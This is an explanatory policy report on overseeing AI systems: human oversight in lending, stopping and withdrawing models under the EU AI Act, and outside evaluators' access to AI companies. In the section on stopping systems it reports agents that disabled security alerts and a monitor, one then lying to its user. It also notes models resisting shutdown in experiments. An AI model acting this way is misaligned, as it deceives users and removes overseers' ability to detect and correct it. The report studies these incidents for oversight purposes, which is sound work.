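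The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in a 2023 experiment on hiring and lending, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Leaving out gender and nationality reduced the lending model's accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%.

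The researchers then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to act as employers or lenders and choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

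The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair models than the generic ones. Even when a model rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model.

This weak influence still changed who was successful. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair models, the gender bias disappeared but the nationality bias did not. With the generic models, they discriminated against women and Italians, even though they had been warned and could have rejected every recommendation. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

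The experiment only loosely resembles a bank, because it used a number-adding task instead of a real job and rejected applicants could not complain. The professionals also got no feedback on their choices. In later interviews and workshops, 13 of them discussed how they make decisions at work. They tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Officers with a good written policy and regular feedback might do better than the participants.

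Walter (2023) argues in a policy brief that organisations should use human overseers only where they have proof that doing so prevents harm in the particular case. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether they do.

### Whether explanations help the overseer

In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, everyone who saw a recommendation also saw a LIME explanation of it, so the results don't isolate the effect of the explanations. Other researchers have compared people who get explanations with people who don't.

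Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people three kinds of task with help from a model that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether or not it was right. In experiments with 3,800 participants, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model calculated its price were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. Green also cites a study in which explanations increased trust even though the explanations were not based on how the algorithm worked.

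Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in hard mazes, where following a highlighted route was much quicker than finding one, but made little difference in easy mazes.

This suggests that a loan officer would benefit more from explanations the officer can check. An officer told that an applicant has been in her job for only two months can compare this with the file in seconds. But the officer has no practical way to check that the applicant's postcode added 2.5 percentage points to her risk, so that explanation may only reassure the officer that the model had a reason.

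Changing the order of work may do more to reduce over-reliance on AI than a better explanation. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before they relied on the AI, for instance by having them decide before they saw its recommendation. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants liked the most effective ones least. A bank that values speed may be reluctant to adopt them.

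### Who takes the blame

Even if human oversight often fails, the overseer may be useful to a company as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that people in this position become "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish wrote that in an automated system, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, even if that person had little control over what happened.

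A crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. According to The Parliament Magazine, a self-driving car alerted its operator only 0.2 seconds before it killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian. At about 40 miles an hour, the car travelled less than four metres in that time. Uber was testing the car, which had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes while the operator's phone streamed a television programme. The operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was at fault for not watching the road, but Uber had chosen to rely on a person staying alert for long periods with almost nothing to do.

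Green describes a similar reaction after police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies that produced the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed a "sloppy" investigation, although he had put the system's error rate at 96%. Police leaders and the companies had far more control over the risk of such errors than the detective on the case did.

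Some financial regulators want to rely less on people checking individual AI outputs. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May that officials at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider such checks inadequate. They think it is more important to keep someone accountable for the whole process.

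This answers part of Elish's concern, because it places responsibility on someone with the power to change the system. A senior manager can't review 20,000 refusals, but she can order a test with planted errors and decide not to use the model if her officers fail it. Some banks and insurers seem to agree. At roundtables in late 2025, summarised by the Bank of England (2026), participants said AI agents challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits around the whole system. These measures may also cost a firm less than employing people to check every output.

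In the UK, named senior managers are personally responsible for particular parts of a financial firm. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks these rules do not fully settle who is accountable when an AI tool behaves unreasonably, because such tools can increasingly make decisions by themselves. A manager who took reasonable steps may escape personal liability even if the tool still caused harm.

Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice in writing and provide evidence that people can oversee the system as planned. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. This would make it harder to blame an operator later for failing at a task that nobody had shown to be possible.

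### Stopping a running system

The deployer's operators are usually the people who stop a system, but a provider that runs the model on its own servers can also cut off access. Either one first needs to know what the system is doing, because Article 14 requires it to halt in a safe state. ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and they count any uncertain state as unsafe.

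A bank can stop a credit-scoring model at almost any moment, since the applications can wait. A refund agent is harder to stop safely. If it halts after sending a payment but before recording it, the next agent may pay the customer again. Engineers can prevent this by combining the payment and the record into an atomic operation, which happens either completely or not at all.

The harm a stop button can prevent also depends on how quickly someone presses it. Suppose a faulty agent makes 20 payments a minute, each of €400. If an operator takes 90 seconds to notice the problem and press the button, the agent will make 30 more payments, worth €12,000 in total. An automatic limit could stop the agent sooner, but it would sometimes interrupt an agent that was working correctly.

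TS 8200 calls a system "out of control" when it is in an unsafe state and can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. Possible causes include a lost connection, a defect, a shortage of resources and a security problem. An auditor can test for these on a copy of the system. She can cut the network connection or overload the server, press the stop button, and measure how long the system keeps acting. She should repeat the test at random moments, since a button that works while the system is idle may fail halfway through a task. She also needs to check that the command reached any other agents the system had started and that the system's passwords no longer work. She can confirm the stop from an independent log, such as the receiving bank's records, but not from the system's own report alone.

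Operators will not use a stop button if they don't know something is wrong. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to the company's security team. It had an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched the company's Slack history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that an agent moving a program to a new system had disconnected the program from a monitor to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

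Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but they took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no "satisfying explanation". Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the company did not consider the incidents among its most severe.

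Whatever the agents' reasons, they had enough access to switch off monitoring that people relied on. A company can reduce this risk by running the monitor from an account that its agents can't change. An auditor can test this by giving an agent ordinary maintenance work close to the monitor and checking whether the alerts still arrive. In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, although the results depend heavily on the instructions and the setting.

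### Withdrawing a model from use

A deployer can stop using a model, but normally only the provider can withdraw it from everyone. Before rolling back, the provider needs to know that the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The rollback took about a day, even though OpenAI ran the model on servers it controlled and had kept the previous version.

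A regulator can force a company to withdraw an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out the procedure for systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. If a national authority has sufficient reason to suspect such a risk, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the EU AI Act. If the system doesn't comply, the company has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, or less if the relevant product law sets a shorter limit. The company must take corrective action for every affected system it has made available in the EU.

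Suppose a provider has sold a credit model to 40 banks in nine countries, and the French authority orders its withdrawal. Carrying out the order takes four steps:

1. **Identify the version.** A product name may cover several sets of weights. The provider can identify one set exactly by computing a digest of the file, as with a log. If it has adjusted the model separately for each bank, there will be 40 digests, and all 40 versions may share the fault.
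2. **Find every deployment.** The provider can start with its customer list, but some banks may have passed the model to subsidiaries or kept it on backup servers. If another company has built the model into its own product, the provider may not know who uses it.
3. **Switch it off.** The provider can block a model that it hosts. Banks that run their own copies have to do this themselves, and they need another way to score applicants in the meantime.
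4. **Confirm.** An authority can check that the old service no longer answers, but the provider might run the same model under a new name. If the authority recorded the model's scores for a few hundred invented applicants before the withdrawal, it can submit the same applicants to the new service. Identical scores to several decimal places would be strong evidence that the old model is still running. According to the European Commission, authorities can also monitor systems remotely and gain access to documentation, data and source code.

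If the company does not act in time, the authority must prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system in its own country. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, with details of the system's origin and supply chain. If none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for practices that the Act bans outright, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other authorities must take appropriate measures too. If there is an objection, the Commission decides. According to SpringLex's online copy of the Act (2024), all member states must restrict the system if the Commission finds the measure justified, and the first country must lift the measure if not. A company that resists an order in France might therefore be able to keep selling the same system elsewhere in the EU for months.

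Article 79 deals with AI systems, but one general-purpose model may underlie thousands of them. Withdrawing a bank's chatbot does not affect a hospital's chatbot built on the same model. *Article 93* (European Commission) therefore lets the Commission request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Before a request is made, the AI Office can open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. *Article 92* (European Commission) lets the AI Office evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do this.

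### Models whose weights are public

These procedures work best when the provider hosts the model. Once the provider has published the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computer, even offline.

| Step | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the version | The provider's records show which version is running | A digest identifies exact copies, but further training changes it |
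| Find every deployment | The provider has a list of accounts | Nobody has a complete list of copies or users |
| Switch it off | The provider blocks access | Everyone who has a copy must stop using it |
| Confirm | Outsiders can query the service and inspect its logs | Authorities can check only the users they know about |

In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone had shared them on a public file-sharing network. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

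A regulator could still order the provider to stop distributing a model and ask websites to remove it. It could also forbid a supervised bank from using the model, and the bank would probably comply. A fraudster with a copy on a private computer could ignore the order, so withdrawal is least effective against the people most likely to misuse the model. Article 93 does not specify how a provider should recall weights that are already public.

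Publishing a model's weights makes the model harder to withdraw from use but easier for outsiders to check. Any auditor can examine the model's internals, retrain it and repeat someone else's tests without the provider's permission. The provider also can't secretly replace the version that the auditor examined.

### Blocking a model before anyone can use it

Because nobody can reliably recall model weights once they have spread, some proposals would let governments intervene earlier. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving government the power to stop, or at least deter, companies from releasing models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. It also warned against overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power.

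In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, extended the idea to training. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the plan includes mandatory risk assessments, independent audits with embedded evaluators, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. It would also let government block training or releases.

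Deciding whether to block training is harder than deciding whether to block a release. Evaluators can test a finished model, but before training starts, they have only the company's plans, the results of earlier models and forecasts. Companies usually save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a regulator could require tests on these copies and stop the run if the results were alarming. The regulator would have to know about the run and be able to confirm that the company had not continued it elsewhere. An order to stop the run would also have to cover the saved copies, since the company could use them to resume training.

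David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He had opposed this general approach in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred to discipline AI companies through product liability instead of an approval regime. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026), he suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown and "becoming a panic".

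Sacks has a point about competition, because a 90-day wait and a team of auditors burden a small company proportionally more than they burden Anthropic. When Amodei made his earlier proposal in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance. A law could reduce the problem by covering only the largest training runs, but the threshold might need frequent revision as training became cheaper.

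Product liability would let companies train models without waiting for permission but make them pay for any harm they caused. It works less well when the harm is irreversible or too large for a company to pay for. People who expect such harm have a strong reason to want the power to block training, but those who consider it far-fetched will mainly see the delay and the risk that officials or established companies misuse that power.

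## How outside evaluators get access, and what they may publish

Somebody outside an AI company needs evidence of what its models can do, whether the government blocks dangerous models or leaves courts to make their developers pay damages. Most of that evidence is on the company's computers. Outsiders can get it through legal power, a contract or an invitation. A financial supervisor can order a bank to hand over its credit model's documentation. A bank that rents a model from another company can insist on a contractual right to inspect it. Researchers usually have neither legal power nor a contract, so they have to wait for an invitation.

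A contract can grant strong access rights. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial law that has applied since January 2025, a bank that relies on an outside technology provider for a critical function must have a contract that gives the bank and its supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. A small bank may still struggle to get such terms from a large AI company.

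Evaluators with deeper access usually have less freedom to publish. Someone who tests a public chatbot from an ordinary account can report whatever she finds, but an authority that reads a company's source code must keep it confidential. An evaluator who works inside an AI company normally has to let the company remove its secrets from her report.

### What authorities can demand under the AI Act

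Article 74 of the AI Act gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and its training and testing data for high-risk systems, as far as their tasks require it. To get the source code, an authority must submit a reasoned request and must need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act. It must also have already exhausted the checks it can make with the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

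The article does not mention a model's weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense, but Annex VII of the Act explicitly lets notified bodies examine a trained model and its parameters when other methods fail. A supervisor investigating a bank's credit model might therefore have to argue that its general powers to demand information cover the weights. It will have little reason to do so before December 2027, when the duties for credit scoring begin.

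The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. A panel of independent scientific experts can ask the Commission to make such a request for the panel's own work. In each request, the Commission must state the purpose and legal basis, set a deadline, and warn the provider of the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

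Under Article 92, the AI Office can test a model itself to check compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026.

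Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code. A supervisor could therefore fine a bank over its use of postcodes without telling the public how much weight the bank's model gave them.

The EU's AI Act gives independent researchers no right of access. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, however, researchers vetted by a national authority can obtain non-public data from the largest online platforms to study systemic risks.

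### Three levels of access

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to the most capable models. Such access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but the Code does not describe what each would involve.

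In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) proposed three levels of access for outside evaluators. They considered access to the model itself, information about it and time to test it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: inputs and outputs only | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
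| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probability of each word | Substantial | The state of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full internals and further training | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Black-box access can give evaluators more than an ordinary customer account does. The company can let them test a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, or it can switch off the filters that block the model's answers. An evaluator who can test only the public version may conclude that the model is harmless when a filter is blocking its dangerous answers.

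Grey-box access can save evaluators a lot of work. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator with black-box access would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the company shows her the probability the model assigns to each word, she can multiply the probabilities of the words in that answer and calculate the rate from a single run. This works only for an exact wording she has thought of in advance.

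Evaluators need time because they often have to repair a faulty test and run it again. Their access before release ranges from none to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They matched these levels to the Code using their own interpretation, based on published work and discussions with experts. They did not test how many more faults evaluators find at each level. On their reading, a company could sometimes satisfy the Code with black-box access and very little information, which is less than many researchers consider adequate for a serious audit.

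### What California and New York require

Two American state laws cover developers of the most capable models, but neither gives outside evaluators a right of access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. The report must state to what extent third-party evaluators took part in assessing those risks, so a company can comply by stating that none did.

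SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and to send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing the secrets, and keep the full text for five years. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

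New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers.

Without a legal right of access, evaluators see what the company agrees to show them. In *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Ruberry (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

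### METR's pilot at four companies

Companies have agreed to much deeper access than these laws require. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents that their own staff used. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed each company as a whole because a model can do harm inside a company long before it is released, or even if it never is.

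The pilot had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and to non-public information about what they could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote a public report on all four and sent them a draft a week before publication, for information and not for approval.

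METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. METR had needed a company's approval to publish under some earlier arrangements, so the fourth step made it more independent.

The terms still favoured the companies. Any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the use of its information. If six companies joined such a pilot and two left after reading harsh private reports, the public would see a report on the other four, with no sign that the worst results were missing. Companies could also redact facts, and METR disclosed redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

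METR disclosed that its need for good relationships with the companies affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though a customer choosing between two of them might have wanted such comparisons. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability".

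### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. These tests also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model.

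In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this kind of access and called on other companies to do the same. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. Anthropic's stated requirements for evaluators include expertise and independence. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

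EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use Anthropic's offices and equipment and have access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories of sensitive information set in advance, and it decides whether a given fact falls within them.

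Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee level" access. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations for a pilot. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access fell short.

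Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. From early December, its staff have six weeks to review selected tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can see raw written reasoning from a handful of models and many records of earlier training and tests. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

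Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six evaluators will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and at whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect such an attempt.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, and can choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

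| Arrangement | Subject | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies | Risks from agents used internally | Companies chose which non-public facts METR could disclose, and could leave without notice |
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments | Anthropic can redact within set categories and decides what they cover |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to subvert safeguards | OpenAI can request redactions, and facts learned from staff need confirmation |
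| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during one large training run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Goodfire will publish some findings, but OpenAI's staff are the main audience |

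Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, restrict when it can publish what OpenAI staff tell it. If an engineer says his team ignored a warning during training, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule keeps office rumours out of the report, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

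Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Some of the most serious risks may arise from these models, so the public could miss the most important results. The complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access and redactions. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management, but it is part of the organisation that controls the company.

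Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

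### A finding with most of its evidence redacted

An invited reviewer can publicly criticize the company that invited it, as METR did in May 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It did not accept Anthropic's argument. It found that a survey of Anthropic's staff was too small and too coarse to support much, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

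Anthropic then gave METR more access. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. The study took about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no money but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

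METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It based this partly on an index of many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

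Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't check much of the assessment, so they have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that another expert might have read differently.

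Anthropic's public statement had also omitted something important. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in a risk report that August that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It admitted that it was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further progress.

METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

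The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But a reader could easily have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and only somebody with the private report could tell that the estimate was almost 2. METR's later estimate of about 2 is not comparable, because Anthropic compared research with AI to research without it, while METR compared models' recent improvement with their improvement in an earlier period.

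The limit matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company reaches this threshold when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. She concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

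METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was more cautious. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Even without the redacted evidence, a regulator can use such a disagreement to decide where to ask questions.

A committee of the British House of Commons requested the full report on 27 November through its chair, Liam Byrne. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

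Byrne's argument is stronger. The danger of helping competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. Each additional reader makes a leak somewhat more likely, however. Commons committees can order people to produce documents, but Parliament has few practical ways to enforce those orders against a company based abroad.

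### Whether an invited evaluator can be independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many personal ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

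Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the work of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Examiners have the legal power to demand records and require changes, and the bank can't make them leave. METR lacks these powers and can do little about a problem except describe it. But examiners publish much less than METR does because US rules treat their examination reports as confidential, so a bank's customers have to trust them to act on what they find.

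Evaluators with legal power can still become too close to the people they evaluate. In 2009, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. He found that its staff had deferred too much to the banks, and described this as regulatory capture. Evaluators who share an office with AI researchers, and may want to work with them again, face similar pressure. Rotating staff can help, as can a waiting period before people move between evaluator and developer jobs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods in its protocols.

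Outside evaluators need to be competent as well as independent. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, argued at a conference that evaluators need expertise suited to the system and consistent methods, because otherwise nobody can compare their results. According to EconoTimes, she also warned that testing only the model may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. People with the right expertise have often worked at AI companies or have friends there, so strict rules on independence could leave few qualified evaluators.

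Even a capable and honest evaluator can contribute to audit washing. Suppose a company invites evaluators to review four of its safety tests and then advertises that independent experts have examined its models. The claim may be true, but customers will probably think the experts examined much more. Evaluators can make audit washing harder by publishing the scope of their review, how much time they had, who paid, and which requests the company refused, but they can't stop the company from quoting only the favourable part.

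An evaluator can threaten to leave if the terms are bad, but the company may then continue with no outside evaluator. If a law required access, the company could no longer avoid scrutiny by ending the relationship. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

### How to check a model and disclose less

Companies have good reasons to protect some information. An evaluator who can retrain a model learns how to defeat its safeguards, and that knowledge would help criminals if it leaked. Word probabilities, which make testing more efficient, can reveal details of a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally pass ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that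 expire automatically, records of which files an evaluator opened, and reading rooms for sensitive documents. These measures take staff time, and some companies lack people with experience of them.

Secure hardware can protect both the company's model and the evaluator's test questions. A secure enclave is a part of a computer that keeps its data and programs hidden even from the computer's owner. The company loads its model into the enclave, and the evaluator loads her questions. The chip then signs a digest of the software so both sides can check that only the agreed program is running. If that program releases only the scores, the evaluator never gets the model's weights, and the company never sees the questions, which it could otherwise train the model to answer.

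Enclaves have practical limits. Some methods require everyone to be online at the same time. The evaluator also has to trust the chip. In 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD systems with equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which an AI company has if it hosts the evaluation on its own premises. Hosting it in a data centre that belongs to neither side would be safer.

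A provider can use cryptography to prove which model produced an answer, without special hardware. As with the proofs for credit models, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights and then proves that the committed model gave a particular answer. This takes much more computation for language models. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes.

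Suppose a provider's chatbot gives 20,000 answers in a week, and proving that one answer came from the stated model takes 15 minutes. One machine would need about 208 days to prove them all. An auditor could instead wait until the provider has recorded every answer and then choose 300 at random for the provider to prove, which would take one machine about three days. If the provider had secretly used another model for 1% of the answers, the sample would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time, and the provider could not produce a valid proof for it. The provider would also have to record the random numbers the model used to choose its words, because otherwise nobody could reproduce the answers exactly.

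The leading models probably have far more than 13 billion weights, so proofs for them would take more computation. A valid proof also shows only which model gave the answer. The auditor would still need to test whether that model is safe, and she could not rule out that the company uses a different one elsewhere.

These methods would have been little help with METR's question about the speed of research, since much of its evidence came from interviews and internal records. But a digest could help with the redactions. If METR published a digest of its unredacted report, a parliamentary committee that later obtained a copy could check that nobody had changed it. A digest of one short redacted figure could reveal the figure, because anyone could try every likely number until one matched. To prevent this, METR would have to add a long random string to the figure before computing the digest, and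 give that string only to people entitled to check the figure.

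## Whether audits encourage explainable systems or can replace them

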